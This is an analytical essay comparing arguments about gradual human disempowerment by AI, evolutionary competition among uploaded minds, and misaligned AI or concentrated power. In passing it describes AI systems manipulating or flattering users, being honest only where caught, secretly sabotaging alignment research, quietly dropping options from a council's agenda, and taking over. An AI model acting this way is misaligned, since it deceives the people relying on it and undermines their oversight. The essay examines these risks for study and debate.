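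The end of growth could also make competition worse, because a population that kept rising would push incomes back towards subsistence. Assadi adds that fast technological change may be protecting today's inefficient customs, since the most competitive way to live keeps changing before it can spread everywhere. Once technology stopped changing, selection would have time to spread it. Slower lineages could keep what they own if property were secure, but otherwise faster ones could continue to take it.

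In nature, slow breeders survive alongside fast ones if they use different resources. Elephants still exist even though bacteria can double in under an hour. Bostrom agrees that minds which enjoy life need only some niche where they do best, and that unconscious machines could make them richer. But he is concerned about competitors for the same hardware and energy.

A society might also be able to ignore mindless lineages until they made up, say, 1% of the population, just as most laws aim to keep crime at a tolerable level rather than eliminate it. If a mindless lineage started as one in a million and everyone else gave up 10% of their growth, it would need about 133 doublings to reach 1%. Even if it doubled every month, that would take 11 years, which ems who think 1,000 times as fast as we do would experience as 11,000 years.

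But they would have to know what to look for. If uploading itself destroyed consciousness, mindless uploads would be competing with biological people, who hardly multiply, and the uploads would reach 1% in just over a year. If outsourcing destroyed it, consciousness would be lost through thousands of small purchases, and there might be no single step at which anyone could say that a mind had gone.

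### Why Bostrom turns to a singleton

Bostrom doesn't think we could prevent joyless or mindless competitors from arising, though that would be the simplest solution. Even if uploads checked every copy for errors, their minds would still change as they learned and enhanced themselves. Also, some people alive today would gladly give up leisure and outsource their minds if it let them make more copies of themselves. He would rather change the economic incentives, for instance by taxing outsourcing and subsidising minds that enjoy life.

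People who value such minds could in theory pay for them without government help. Bostrom gives several reasons to doubt that they would pay enough. More productive competitors might rob them, or lobby for laws that favour the competitors. Their descendants might stop caring. And if a million people want joyful minds to exist in the distant future, each can see that one contribution makes almost no difference, so perhaps nobody contributes.

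A single country couldn't solve the problem with taxes and subsidies either. It would produce less than its neighbours, and competition between countries would undo what it had achieved at home. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton, which has no outside competitors, could control evolution. A singleton might be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance of great powers, or a moral code that people everywhere enforced.

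He considers whether minds that enjoy life could defend themselves through coalitions instead. In a war over resources, alliances would probably include both joyful and joyless minds. If minds could prove that they were permanently committed to an alliance, some of the joyful ones might end up on the winning side and be permanently safe. But this would be a dangerous way to reach safety, and a permanent alliance that enforced laws on all its members would itself be a singleton.

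The reasoning holds if enjoying life slows growth and faster growers can take what slower ones need. Bostrom says we have no strong reason to believe or to reject that things will go this way by default.

A singleton would have its own dangers. Shulman thinks superorganisms would make one easier to build, because rival countries could send joint inspection teams of loyal copies and regularly restore them to a saved state so that the inspectors couldn't pass on secrets. A government could use the same method to assign a loyal police officer to every resident. Assadi quotes Caplan, the economist who reviewed Hanson's book, as warning that a global tyranny might last much longer than earlier ones. Its leaders would see no better-run country next door, and they could let the economy stagnate without falling behind anyone.

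### Competition that people can govern

Some competition is under control. Businesses, for example, compete for customers under rules that governments set and can change if they dislike the results. Assadi reserves the term "evolutionary future" for one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Such a future might be good or bad.

His historical example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but they got more food from each piece of land, so there were more of them and they tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to leave, die or take up farming. They couldn't have agreed to stop farming from spreading, because nobody could coordinate people across continents.

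Assadi describes three things that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination without one, or such a strong advantage for defenders that groups can ignore their competitors. The third departs most from Bostrom. Hunter-gatherers in the Andaman Islands kept their way of life partly because, for a long time, farmers had no ships that could reach them. The expansion of the universe will eventually separate groups of galaxies in the same way, but defenders would have to hold out for tens of billions of years until then.

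Coordination has worked on a small scale. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences, divided the sea into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day. They enforced these rules themselves. Countries also restricted CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Agreements like these are easier to keep when cheating is visible and brings little gain. A ban on mindless software would be much harder to enforce, because inspectors would have to understand almost any program well enough that its owner couldn't fool them.

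Technology might help with this, but it could also help countries cheat. Assadi discusses machines that rivals would build together to enforce a treaty, and describes a 2015 programming contest in which entrants had to corrupt a nuclear inspection system without making the code look suspicious. The winning program could make an object with very little nuclear material pass for a warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

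If competition always leads to an evolutionary future when all three safeguards are missing, then

chance of an evolutionary future ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither of the others)

Assadi gives no numbers. If we put the three chances at 70%, 60% and 50%, the result is at least 21%. He argues that dismissing the possibility requires high confidence in at least one safeguard, but moderate confidence in each can be enough. If each had a 78% chance of existing even when the earlier ones had failed, the formula would give only about 1%. Such high figures are hard to justify, though, because the safeguards could easily fail together. For example, governments that distrust each other too much to form a world state would probably also struggle to keep a treaty.

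## The view that institutions stop serving people they no longer need

A government at war needs fit and willing soldiers, and people to make and pay for their weapons. This gives even people who can't vote some influence over their rulers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people largely because they need them, and that AI could end this need. People could then lose most of their influence even if every AI did exactly as it was told.

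### The argument in six claims

The paper came out in January 2025, and a shorter version, *Position* (2025), appeared that July at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. Its argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep them this way partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because none of these systems can function without human work and thought.
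3. If AI takes over the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken, and outcomes might drift away from what people want.
4. Where these systems already reward harmful behaviour, AI may be better at collecting the rewards.
5. Economies, cultures and states affect one another, so trouble in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift together, people will probably end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to stay alive.

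People use explicit control when they vote, strike or boycott a company. Implicit control works without anyone trying to use it. A commuter can buy coffee at seven in the morning because farmers, drivers and baristas want her money, and she has money because somebody wants her work. Kulveit and colleagues think that implicit control may matter more, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," said David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of the paper's six authors, in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

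Being needed protects people only if they can refuse to cooperate, or if those in charge get more out of them by treating them well. Slaveholders needed the people they enslaved, but that need did not protect those people.

The conclusion that people would probably lose their influence also goes further than the premises, which are only that outcomes might drift away from what people want. Losing one source of good treatment is a disaster only if the others, such as votes, laws and affection, aren't enough without it. The argument therefore depends on what would happen in each system.

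Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019) anticipated part of this view. It described a slow decline in which AI systems pursue what people can measure. If a city rewarded an AI system for lowering reported crime, for example, the system might make crimes harder to report. Christiano also warned that training could produce systems that try to expand their own influence and eventually cause a sudden breakdown.

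Kulveit and colleagues' argument holds even if the AI pursues the right goal. An AI could reduce crime exactly as a city asked, and residents would still lose influence if the city no longer needed them as police officers, clerks or taxpayers. Christiano now stresses a faster danger, an AI takeover. In lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he put the chance of one at about 50% if people built AI as fast as they could.

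### The economy

People do most of the buying and earn most of the income from production in the United States, where consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP and pay for work about 60%. They can also steer the economy on purpose, for instance by refusing to work for a tobacco company, but refusing has little effect once the company can hire competent AI workers.

Companies will replace people if machines are cheaper, but Kulveit and colleagues describe two less obvious pressures to do so. Governments tax wages and regulate working conditions, while AI labour faces few such costs. People also stop learning skills they expect AI to take over. If students avoid radiology because they doubt the job will exist in ten years, hospitals run short of radiologists and have more reason to buy AI.

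People may lose influence before they lose their jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) points out that workers will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. A journalist who lets an AI assistant choose her stories and her wording is still employed, but her articles may no longer express the values of a human newsroom. If her articles outsell those of journalists who work without AI, more of the news will be produced this way.

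Owners could lose influence in the same way. In *The Silent Consensus*, an essay based on a lecture at Harvard, Dean Ball of OpenAI imagines a company where people only slow the work down, which gives its owners a strong incentive to give up control. thezvi reports in *Being Against Handoverism* that the AI researchers Jan Leike and Boaz Barak reject such a handover. But in Ball's scenario, competition from companies that have already handed over control is enough to push owners to do the same, even if they don't want to.

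In relative disempowerment, consumers' share of spending would shrink, and most investment might go into computing for purposes people don't care about. In absolute disempowerment, machines might outbid people for necessities, or companies might stop making things that only people use. Even then, entertainment could be almost free, because making it takes a lot of cognitive work but very little land.

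Goods don't disappear just because the people who buy them account for a small share of spending. Shops sell left-handed scissors because left-handed people pay for them, even though they are a minority. People would go without only if they became too poor or the goods became too expensive.

Duvenaud thinks this could take a long time. He imagines people enjoying their luxury apartments while the machine economy keeps doubling, until land, power or some other basic resource runs short. Others might then regard a family that keeps an acre for itself as criminally decadent, because the same resources could run millions of virtual minds that seem more deserving. The notes to a later Future of Life Institute interview, *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover*, list the related worry that aligning AI to humanity may become unpopular. But Duvenaud admits he has no "slam-dunk story"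 for why people wouldn't keep collecting a small rent forever.

### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues treat beliefs, customs and art as things that compete to be copied. Until now, all of them have needed human hosts. A good recipe spreads because the people who cook it eat well. An ideology that required its followers to starve would soon run out of followers, and groups with very harmful beliefs have tended to lose out to other groups. This dependence on people has limited how harmful ideologies can be, but only loosely, since some have driven people to genocide. If AI systems could spread an ideology and act on it, even this limit would disappear, because the ideology could outlive the people it harmed.

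This part of the argument requires AI systems that act on ideas as well as copy them, either for reasons of their own or because a few people tell them to. A library can preserve a murderous ideology for centuries without any believers, but the ideology harms nobody until somebody acts on it.

The paper's example of a machine-friendly idea is Sydney, a moody and sometimes manipulative personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and these texts ended up in the training data of later models. Llama 3.1, another company's model, behaved similarly after a few lines of prompting. This shows that a pattern can pass from one AI to another through public text. But people did most of the spreading because they found Sydney fascinating, and by the paper's own account it did little harm.

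People have good reasons to let AI into their culture. An AI companion has endless patience, which few friends have, and AI can write a story or a song for a single person. As more conversation and entertainment passes through AI, people who avoid it miss more of what others are talking about. People also haven't yet learned to protect themselves from it, as they slowly did with spam emails.

The paper's example of relative disempowerment is Indigenous peoples in North America. Many of their artists have better tools and reach more people than ever, but their cultures have little influence on the states they live in. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems would fight cultural battles with one another and use people as a resource. Most people would rely on those same systems to explain what the battles were about.

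### The state

States need people to pay taxes, run offices and fight. Kulveit and colleagues follow the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this need pushed rulers to build more responsive institutions. A state that wants skilled workers and motivated soldiers has reason to provide schools and extend political rights. They add that in South Korea and Taiwan, authoritarian governments invested in education and the rule of law, which helped bring about democracy two generations later. Even a dictator depends on police officers, who can refuse orders to shoot.

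Governments could use AI officials that don't tire or take bribes, and AI security forces that don't refuse orders. A government that chose not to might fall behind its rivals. Duvenaud expects politicians to promise voters that humans will stay involved in decisions, then find that keeping the promise puts the country at too great a disadvantage.

Under relative disempowerment, elections could continue while politicians asked AI which laws to propose and what existing laws mean. Homeland Security News Wire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) interviews Benjamin Boudreaux of the research organisation RAND, who modelled this kind of disempowerment with the mathematician Alvin Moon. AI might replace human decision-makers or join them as a voting member. In the least visible case, which Boudreaux calls agenda control, AI only chooses the options. A town council might debate three flood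 defences and vote freely without learning that the AI had dropped a fourth.

In absolute disempowerment, the state would treat human judgement as a source of error or a security risk and remove it. Surveillance would let the state stop protests before they began.

Duvenaud has since described how this might happen in a democracy. Governments let people move about freely partly because people have to get to work, and most are too busy to protest all day. If 30% or 40% of people had no job and lived on a universal basic income, they could become full-time activists. Governments might then restrict their freedom to keep the state from collapsing. Citizens might also turn on one another, since one group's gain from a fixed budget is another's loss. Duvenaud concedes that they could instead work together to increase the budget.

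Wiblin pointed out a tension in this, since protesters who can make the state collapse still have a great deal of power. Whether they keep it depends on how soon machines can suppress them cheaply, which Duvenaud does not estimate.

Oil states are the closest thing to a present-day test. Their governments live on oil revenue rather than taxes, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that this makes them less responsive to their citizens. But those citizens aren't always poor. Qatar pays its citizens generous pensions. *Position* (2026), a separate paper that proposes a tax on AI tokens, claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Oil states are better evidence that people can lack a political voice when their government doesn't need their taxes than that they end up poor.

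### From an automated factory to a weaker vote

CBS News describes a hammer factory that can illustrate how these losses might reinforce one another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the factory employs 100 people at $50,000 each, and that the government takes 30% of wages and 20% of profits. The factory then replaces all its workers with robots. Some years later, it sells far more hammers, and the government pays each former worker $20,000 a year.

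| Each year | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | $5 million | 0 |
| Profits of the factory and its robot supplier | $1 million | $20 million |
| Tax on wages | $1.5 million | 0 |
| Tax on profits | $0.2 million | $4 million |
| Payments to former workers | 0 | $2 million |
| Left for other public spending | $1.7 million | $2 million |

The government has slightly more to spend, and nobody starves. But the workers used to provide 88% of the tax and now provide none. The government would have lost $1.5 million a year if they had all emigrated before automation, whereas it would save $2 million if they did so now.

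Suppose the former workers campaign to double the tax on profits so that their payments can rise. The increase would cost the two companies $4 million a year, so they could spend almost that much on lobbying and advertising to prevent it and still save money. Before automation, it would have cost them only $200,000. If the companies also win a tax break for robots, they can automate more and afford more lobbying. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money this way to influence laws and public attitudes.

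The payments make up for what the economy no longer gives people, but they also make people depend on the state just when it has less reason to listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden. A worker who fell out with her employer could look for a different one, but someone who lives on public money can't easily choose a different government. Other remedies have similar side effects. Protecting people from manipulative AI content gives the state power over what they can say and read. Giving citizens more direct control over the state also gives more power to anyone who can manipulate public opinion.

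The last step in this argument is the weakest. The 100 former workers still have 100 votes after the tax base changes, and they have a strong reason to vote for higher payments. To weaken their representation, the companies would have to win over voters, capture politicians or find a government willing to ignore elections. The companies' new wealth makes the first two easier but doesn't guarantee success.

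### Would people let it happen?

On this view, nearly all the feedback makes matters worse. Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that societies also push back. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Many workers now under threat are skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise than the textile workers did.

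People who expect AI to replace them might restrict it long before it could, just as customers who act on a rumour can ruin a healthy bank. Jedlička calls such a turning point a "social singularity", meaning that the expectation of superhuman AI provokes a response strong enough to redirect its development. Warnings about gradual disempowerment could help prevent it by contributing to such a response.

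Jedlička also doubts that the loss would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues expect. He expects countries to take different paths, some of which could reverse. The European Union has stronger protections for workers, and China's Communist Party keeps tight control over how companies use AI.

He is right that a serious account has to include resistance, but it is a little unfair to say that Kulveit and colleagues portray people as passive. They ask why people wouldn't coordinate to stop the process, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. They don't show that this influence would be stronger than the backlash.

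Jedlička doesn't show that institutions will keep serving people they no longer need. The machine-breakers he cites had little lasting effect, and he accepts that a failed revolt can strengthen those in power. Different national paths also wouldn't help much if the countries that kept people in charge lost out to those that didn't. He concedes that some paths may still end in disempowerment, and that people could gradually lose power for a long time before a revolt interrupted the process.

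### What would make the loss permanent

A company that lets AI do its accounts can hire accountants again if it dislikes the results. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose their influence and permanently lack any realistic means of getting it back. Gradual change could explain why people fail to notice the loss, but not why they couldn't undo it later.

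Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, proposes that people could gradually lose power through policy myopia, the habit of dealing with visible crises and neglecting hidden risks. Sahoo expects AI systems that compete for attention to make this habit worse. Governments would move their experts from prevention to emergencies until nobody was left who could plan ahead or challenge an AI's advice. Meanwhile, the AI would keep following the values people gave it years earlier, even after they had changed their minds.

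His model tracks an institution's capacity, meaning its ability to question and change what AI recommends:

next year's capacity = this year's capacity × (1 − δ × D − α)

D is the share of decisions that the institution leaves to AI. δ (delta) is the yearly loss of capacity from delegating, which Sahoo sets at 8% for an institution that delegates everything. α (alpha) is a further loss of 9% in any year when people don't use their skills. If an institution delegates everything and its staff never practise, it loses 17% of its remaining capacity each year. Sahoo assumes a threshold below which recovery is not feasible, and his simulated institutions cross it after 15 to 20 years. With other values of δ and α, they take 8 to 50 years.

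But capacity can never rise in the equation, which multiplies it each year by a number no greater than 1. Recovery is therefore impossible from the first day, wherever the threshold lies. Sahoo argues that institutions wouldn't rebuild because human experts would have to compete for money with better and cheaper AI. That may be true, but Sahoo builds it into the model rather than testing it.

Suppose instead that an institution rebuilds a fraction r of its missing capacity every year by hiring and training people. If it still loses 17% a year, its capacity settles at r ÷ (r + 0.17).

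| Missing capacity rebuilt each year | Capacity after 10 years | Capacity after 20 years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Sahoo's equation) | 16% | 2% | 0% |
| 1% | 19% | 7% | 6% |
| 5% | 29% | 23% | 23% |
| 17% | 51% | 50% | 50% |

A modest effort to rebuild is enough to prevent a total loss. The outcome therefore depends on whether institutions would keep paying for that effort, which Sahoo's simulations can't show.

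Sahoo's historical evidence doesn't settle the question either. He reports that American federal spending on prevention, such as preparedness and long-term planning, fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, after adjusting for inflation. He also says its share of all federal spending fell from 86% to 52%, which can't be right, because the federal government spends trillions. The percentages would fit a total of about $175 billion, so they probably cover only selected programmes. AI also had little to do with federal budgets for most of that period. At most, the figures suggest emergencies can crowd out prevention for a long time. Sahoo notes that one country's budget is too little evidence, and that his smooth equations leave out revolutions.

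Force is a more convincing reason people might not recover their influence. Citizens who regretted what they had delegated could once hope that soldiers would refuse to fire on them. Kulveit and colleagues point out that replacing soldiers with machines might remove this last resort. Competition between countries could also make the loss hard to reverse, because a country that put people back in charge might fall behind. Both obstacles could arise whether people lost their influence over fifty years or in a week. If machines do the policing, it matters a great deal whether they obey an elected government, a few powerful people or nobody at all.

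Duvenaud puts the chance of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of almost everything he values, at 70% to 80%. This estimate includes other risks besides gradual disempowerment. In the future he considers most likely, people gradually lose some of their influence, and then alignment fails or AI takes over more quickly. He says his estimate would be only 5% to 10% if he thought it good for competition to flourish without humans.

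## The view that misaligned AI and concentrated power are the real dangers

A president with an army of machines doesn't need citizens to fight for her. She gains the power they lose if the machines obey her, but she loses power too if the machines only appear to obey. Tom Davidson, who studies the risks of advanced AI, argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that the most convincing stories of gradual disempowerment either leave a small group of people in charge or depend on misaligned AI. He considers gradual disempowerment a useful way to look at those two dangers, but not an important danger of its own.

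### Why some people might stay in control

*Position* presents gradual disempowerment as a threat to humanity as a whole. Davidson doubts that it would reach everybody if AI were aligned.

He starts with the income that people no longer earn as wages, which has to go to someone. If AIs earn nothing, it all goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AIs do earn wages, competition should push wages down to running costs, as it does for Hanson's ems, and leave the AIs little to save. If AIs earned more than that, governments could tax the income at over 50% and give the proceeds to people.

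One of the paper's authors replied that the same argument would wrongly rule out lasting success for companies, since competition pushes their revenue towards their costs too. Yet some companies earn more than they spend and build a lasting lead. An AI-run business could also pass off its own consumption as investment, which would make it hard to tax.

Davidson argues that people with money would also shape culture. AIs might write all the songs, but people would choose which ones to pay for. He expects people hooked on harmful content to fare visibly worse and lose status, and others to copy those who are flourishing.

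Kulveit answered that this takes people's tastes as given, when culture largely creates them. His example is that anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan influence what Elon Musk thinks, although Musk is more than ten million times as rich as the people who run them. Davidson replied that people would own the AIs that produce culture, and that an idea that really incapacitated Musk would also make him lose his influence. The example shows that wealth doesn't protect a person's beliefs. But it shows some people influencing another person, so it is weak evidence that all people would lose out.

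Davidson accepts that governments might stop serving most citizens, but he doubts that the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would lose control. If AI were aligned, they would have truthful assistants to warn them before that happened. They would also deal with one another repeatedly, so anyone who broke an agreement would risk losing the benefits of later ones. At worst, they could retreat to a bunker while their AIs competed, then collect whatever the AIs had won.

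He therefore guesses that extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI is about ten times more likely than everyone being disempowered despite solved alignment. The guess comes from notes that he calls "very rough" and wrote after a couple of days with the paper. He gives no absolute probabilities, but if the chance of the two larger dangers were 30%, his guess would imply about a 3% chance of disempowerment despite solved alignment.

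### Why the few might stop investing in everyone else

Even if Davidson is right, most people could lose nearly all their influence. Drago and Laine explain how in *The Intelligence Curse*. States build schools, courts and roads partly because productive citizens pay more tax. Technology companies offer free meals and laundry because their engineers could leave for a competitor. Once AI does the work, states and companies no longer get a return on these investments.

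Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state spends $150,000 on a girl's education and she later pays $400,000 more in tax because of it. Even a selfish ruler would fund her education. If AI takes the jobs she would have had, he spends the same $150,000 and collects no extra tax.

Parents might still want human teachers for their children. Drago and Laine reply that this misses the point, because nobody in power would have an incentive to fund the schools. That is true of public schools under a ruler who cares only about revenue, but parents who owned enough capital could still pay for teachers themselves.

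Drago and Laine expect governments to get their money from AI companies instead. Taxes on companies made up 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, whereas Saudi Arabia gets about 75% of its revenue from oil. They think AI would weaken the incentive to invest in people more than oil does, because oil can run out and its owners still need some human workers and soldiers. They also think a country that taxed its AI companies to fund a basic income for everyone could fall behind countries that didn't. But they acknowledge that Norway and Oman shared their oil wealth widely, so bad incentives don't always lead to neglect.

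Davidson accepts that power could become concentrated without a coup, if the elite let markets and culture take their course. He worries more about AI-enabled coups, since they would leave power in even fewer hands.

### What "aligned" has to mean

Kulveit agrees that gradual disempowerment would require misalignment if "aligned" meant that AI did what humanity would want after careful and informed reflection. But he thinks people usually use the word in a weaker sense, to mean that an AI does what its developer wants and approves of, and resolves conflicts between those wants in a way that isn't egregiously bad. He thinks even the people nominally in charge could lose control with that kind of alignment.

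For example, a government's AI might be loyal to the state as an institution. Officials would then approve decisions they had no real part in. Kulveit compares them to the British king. In the 13th century, the king had a large say in customs charges and could spend the money. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which descends from the bodies that collected those charges, still collects money in his name, but he decides almost nothing. If the AI were loyal to the president rather than the state, the republic would become a personal dictatorship, which Kulveit expects both citizens and the rest of the state to resist.

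Davidson asked why the officials wouldn't see this coming and change the AI's goals, and why an AI loyal to the state wouldn't pursue the state's formal goals, such as protecting its people. Another reader pointed out that English kings hardly lost their power unnoticed, since Charles I was beheaded after fighting Parliament and James II was overthrown. That supports Davidson's claim that rulers notice when they are losing power, but it offers less reassurance that they can keep it, because both kings resisted and lost.

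The disagreement is about more than terminology. Davidson said that even with Kulveit's weaker kind of alignment, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power. Another of the paper's authors thinks the most likely problem is that safe AI will perform much worse than unsafe AI. Developers might then know how to align AI but leave it misaligned to avoid falling behind.

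Kulveit also doubts that people could keep their share by owning a little of everything. He relies on Beren's point that index funds miss the new firms where most growth happens. A pension fund can reach some of these firms through venture capital, but middlemen take a cut at every stage and the saver has no say in what the firms do.

Davidson replied that people's AIs could invest for them as venture capitalists do. In the same discussion, someone replying on Kulveit's behalf noted that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI or Anthropic at the time, however good their advice. But the same laws would keep out most AIs. Unless AIs inside the new firms could hold wealth, the gains would go to the people allowed to invest, which is the concentration of power Davidson predicts.

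Ownership would also depend more on the state than it does now. A worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, but someone who lives entirely on her savings can't.

### Would honest advisers stop the drift?

When Kulveit and colleagues published their paper, several readers on the forum LessWrong objected that honest AI would let people notice the drift and correct it. If a chief executive asks where her company is heading and learns that she will soon lose control of it, she will ask how to prevent that, if only to keep her own power.

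Steve Byrnes, another commenter, found this somewhat persuasive but proposed a "law of conservation of wisdom": an AI that gives people what they want can't make them wise if they don't want to be. Hugo Chávez, the president of Venezuela, could have asked the world's best economists about price controls, and they would have warned against them, but he either didn't ask or didn't listen. Byrnes also cites the American officials who outlawed some COVID testing early in the pandemic. With an AI assistant, they probably would have asked about the standard procedure or how to avoid blame, rather than whether to ban tests.

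These examples show that good advice often goes unused. But price controls mainly hurt people other than the rulers who impose them, and rulers tend to pay more attention to threats to their own position. Honest advisers would therefore protect the powerful better than they protect everyone else. Davidson also thinks such advisers are more likely to give enough warning of a disaster that kills everyone than of a future that is much worse than it could have been.

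A ruler might also understand the warning and accept the loss. One of the paper's authors imagines people who agree to be rich and powerful for a hundred years and then let their AI take over. If enough rivals made that bargain, anyone who refused could lose power long before the hundred years were up.

### A town where everyone has a loyal representative

Kulveit thinks giving every citizen a completely loyal AI representative would help but wouldn't solve the problem, because companies and governments would have representatives too. Companies today rely on human thinking, so a clever individual can sometimes outwit a large corporation. Kulveit says it would probably be easier to upload Google than a person. He expects a citizen represented by a cheap model to lose to a corporation whose representative runs on vast amounts of compute.

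Imagine a town of 10,000 adults that must vote on whether to let a company build a data centre. The centre would raise each adult's electricity bill by $500 a year, or $5 million in total, and earn the company $4 million a year. Each resident's representative runs on one server, and the company's runs on 10,000.

The representatives warn their owners about the bills, and the town seems certain to vote no. Extra servers don't give the company extra votes. So far, the case supports Davidson.

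The company then offers $600 a year to 5,001 residents if they vote yes. A resident who accepts ends up $100 better off, but she may lose $500 if she refuses and a neighbour takes her place, so a loyal representative advises her to accept. The company pays about $3 million and keeps $1 million. The other 4,999 residents pay higher bills and get nothing. The town as a whole loses about $2 million a year, even though every representative has served its owner faithfully.

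The residents could have prevented this by agreeing in advance to refuse such an offer. But with more compute, the company's representative might work out which residents would settle for the least and reach all of them before the slower representatives had agreed on anything. Even if each AI on the company's side were no smarter than a resident's, the company would have an advantage because its AIs would all pursue one plan, while the residents' AIs would serve 10,000 people who want different things.

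But the residents don't need to be fast if they already have a law against buying votes. This is close to Kulveit's own remedy, a state committed to empowering its citizens. A weak representative can also protect its owner with a simple rule. It may not find the trap in a 40,000-page contract, but it can tell her not to sign anything it can't understand.

Refusing works less well if the company can build in the next town. The residents might then get no compensation and still pay more for electricity, because the two towns share a grid. The difference in compute is therefore most dangerous when people can't realistically refuse.

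Even if the company wins, its owners are still people. The case shows how loyal representatives could fail to protect most citizens, but it doesn't explain how the owners would lose control of a loyal AI. There is little evidence on how unequal representatives bargain, and more would help. Kulveit's research group tried to study this experimentally but had to cut the work to almost nothing for lack of funding.

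### Davidson's strongest case against himself

Davidson also tried to write the most plausible story in which everyone loses control. In his story, about 20 companies build frontier AI, several rival blocs have their own systems, and hundreds of smaller firms adapt them for customers. The AIs don't try to seize power, but they use much of what they produce for purposes that people don't value.

People use them anyway because they gain from it individually. Suppose a business owner without AI makes $100,000 a year. With AI, her business produces $20 million, but the AI spends 99% of this on its own projects and leaves her $200,000. She still earns twice as much as a rival who refuses to use it. If everyone does the same, people receive only 1% of what the economy produces.

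Culture changes to justify this. People come to believe that AIs have a right to pursue their own projects, or that the distant future doesn't matter. Companies sell AIs that flatter their users and play down the danger. The people who still want the truth are less keen to use AI or found AI companies, so their share of wealth shrinks.

The elite don't stop it because there are hundreds of them, they don't expect to die, and some hate each other too much to make a deal. They also can't easily verify each other's promises. To check that another country's AI will keep an agreement, an AI would have to inspect that AI's code and training data, but the other country won't let an AI it hasn't checked see its secrets.

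Davidson found this story coherent but doubted that culture would change so much. Radical changes often happen as older generations die, and he expects people to live much longer. One of the paper's authors replied that old people usually lose influence well before they die, because they retire and lose touch.

He then tried to tell the story with alignment solved and found it more convincing than he expected. Companies could build truthful AI but would choose not to, because it would make them look bad and customers would prefer flattery. In time, even the companies' owners might believe their own AI's excuses. A few people who wanted the truth could still build loyal AIs and keep their share of wealth, but that share might be less than 1%. They would lose if everyone voted on how to use the resources of space.

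He still doesn't consider this a large threat. AIs have to be truthful about things users can check, and he thinks this honesty might extend to other questions. Employees would also have strong reasons to want truthful models for themselves. The first argument is less certain, since an AI could learn to be honest only where someone might catch it lying.

### Can AI stay half-aligned?

The story with misaligned AI requires systems loyal enough not to seize power but not loyal enough to serve people well. Davidson suspects that this partial alignment is unstable. People could set millions of AIs to work on alignment while they were gradually losing influence, with each AI thinking more than 100 times as fast as a person. If the AIs were loyal enough to make progress, they would build better-aligned successors, which would make further progress. If they secretly sabotaged the work, the danger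 would be power-seeking AI.

The AIs might also do the work badly without hiding it. Davidson thinks people would probably notice and try to fix the problem. They might succeed, or they might accidentally create an AI that seeks power.

He concedes that alignment might become harder as AIs grow more capable and take on more complex work. Suppose each generation of AIs fixes a fifth of the remaining alignment problems, while greater complexity multiplies what is left by some factor:

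problems in the next generation = problems now × 0.8 × complexity factor

After ten generations, a factor of 1.1 leaves only 28% of the problems, while a factor of 1.4 triples them. The number stays constant only if the factor is exactly 1.25, which supports Davidson's suspicion. But at 1.23, 85% of the problems would remain after ten generations, so a middling level could last long enough to matter. The formula also assumes that people can recognise alignment problems.

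Misalignment could also become more dangerous if humans lose relevance. One reader of Davidson's notes argued that even serious misalignment might not be catastrophic if the economy still needed people. Another added that terrible governments mostly haven't starved or killed a large part of their population, and thought this was because those governments needed their people.

### Competition and the power to coordinate

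Davidson and his critics disagree most about whether competition is stronger than people's ability to coordinate. The answer depends partly on how much competitors lose by keeping people in charge.

In a hypothetical example, two countries start with economies of the same size, and each economy doubles every period if the country reinvests everything. One country does this, while the other first spends some of its resources on supporting its people and keeping them in control. The table shows the size of the second country's economy relative to the first's.

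| What the second country spends each period | After 1 doubling of the rival | After 10 doublings | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed amount, 1% of its starting output | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| A fixed amount, 30% of its starting output | 70% | 40% | 40% |
| 1% of its output at the time | 99% | 90% | 0% |
| 30% of its output at the time | 70% | 3% | 0% |

A fixed cost takes up a smaller share of an economy as the economy grows, so a country that bears one eventually stops shrinking relative to its rival. If the cost is small, the country can stay almost as large as its rival, but a large cost can leave it less than half as large. Food and housing for a stable population might be a fixed cost. A cost that grows with the economy eventually ruins the country's position, even if it is only 1% of the economy. Checking a constant fraction of what AIs do would be this kind of cost, and so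 would using safe AI if it always performs worse than unsafe AI.

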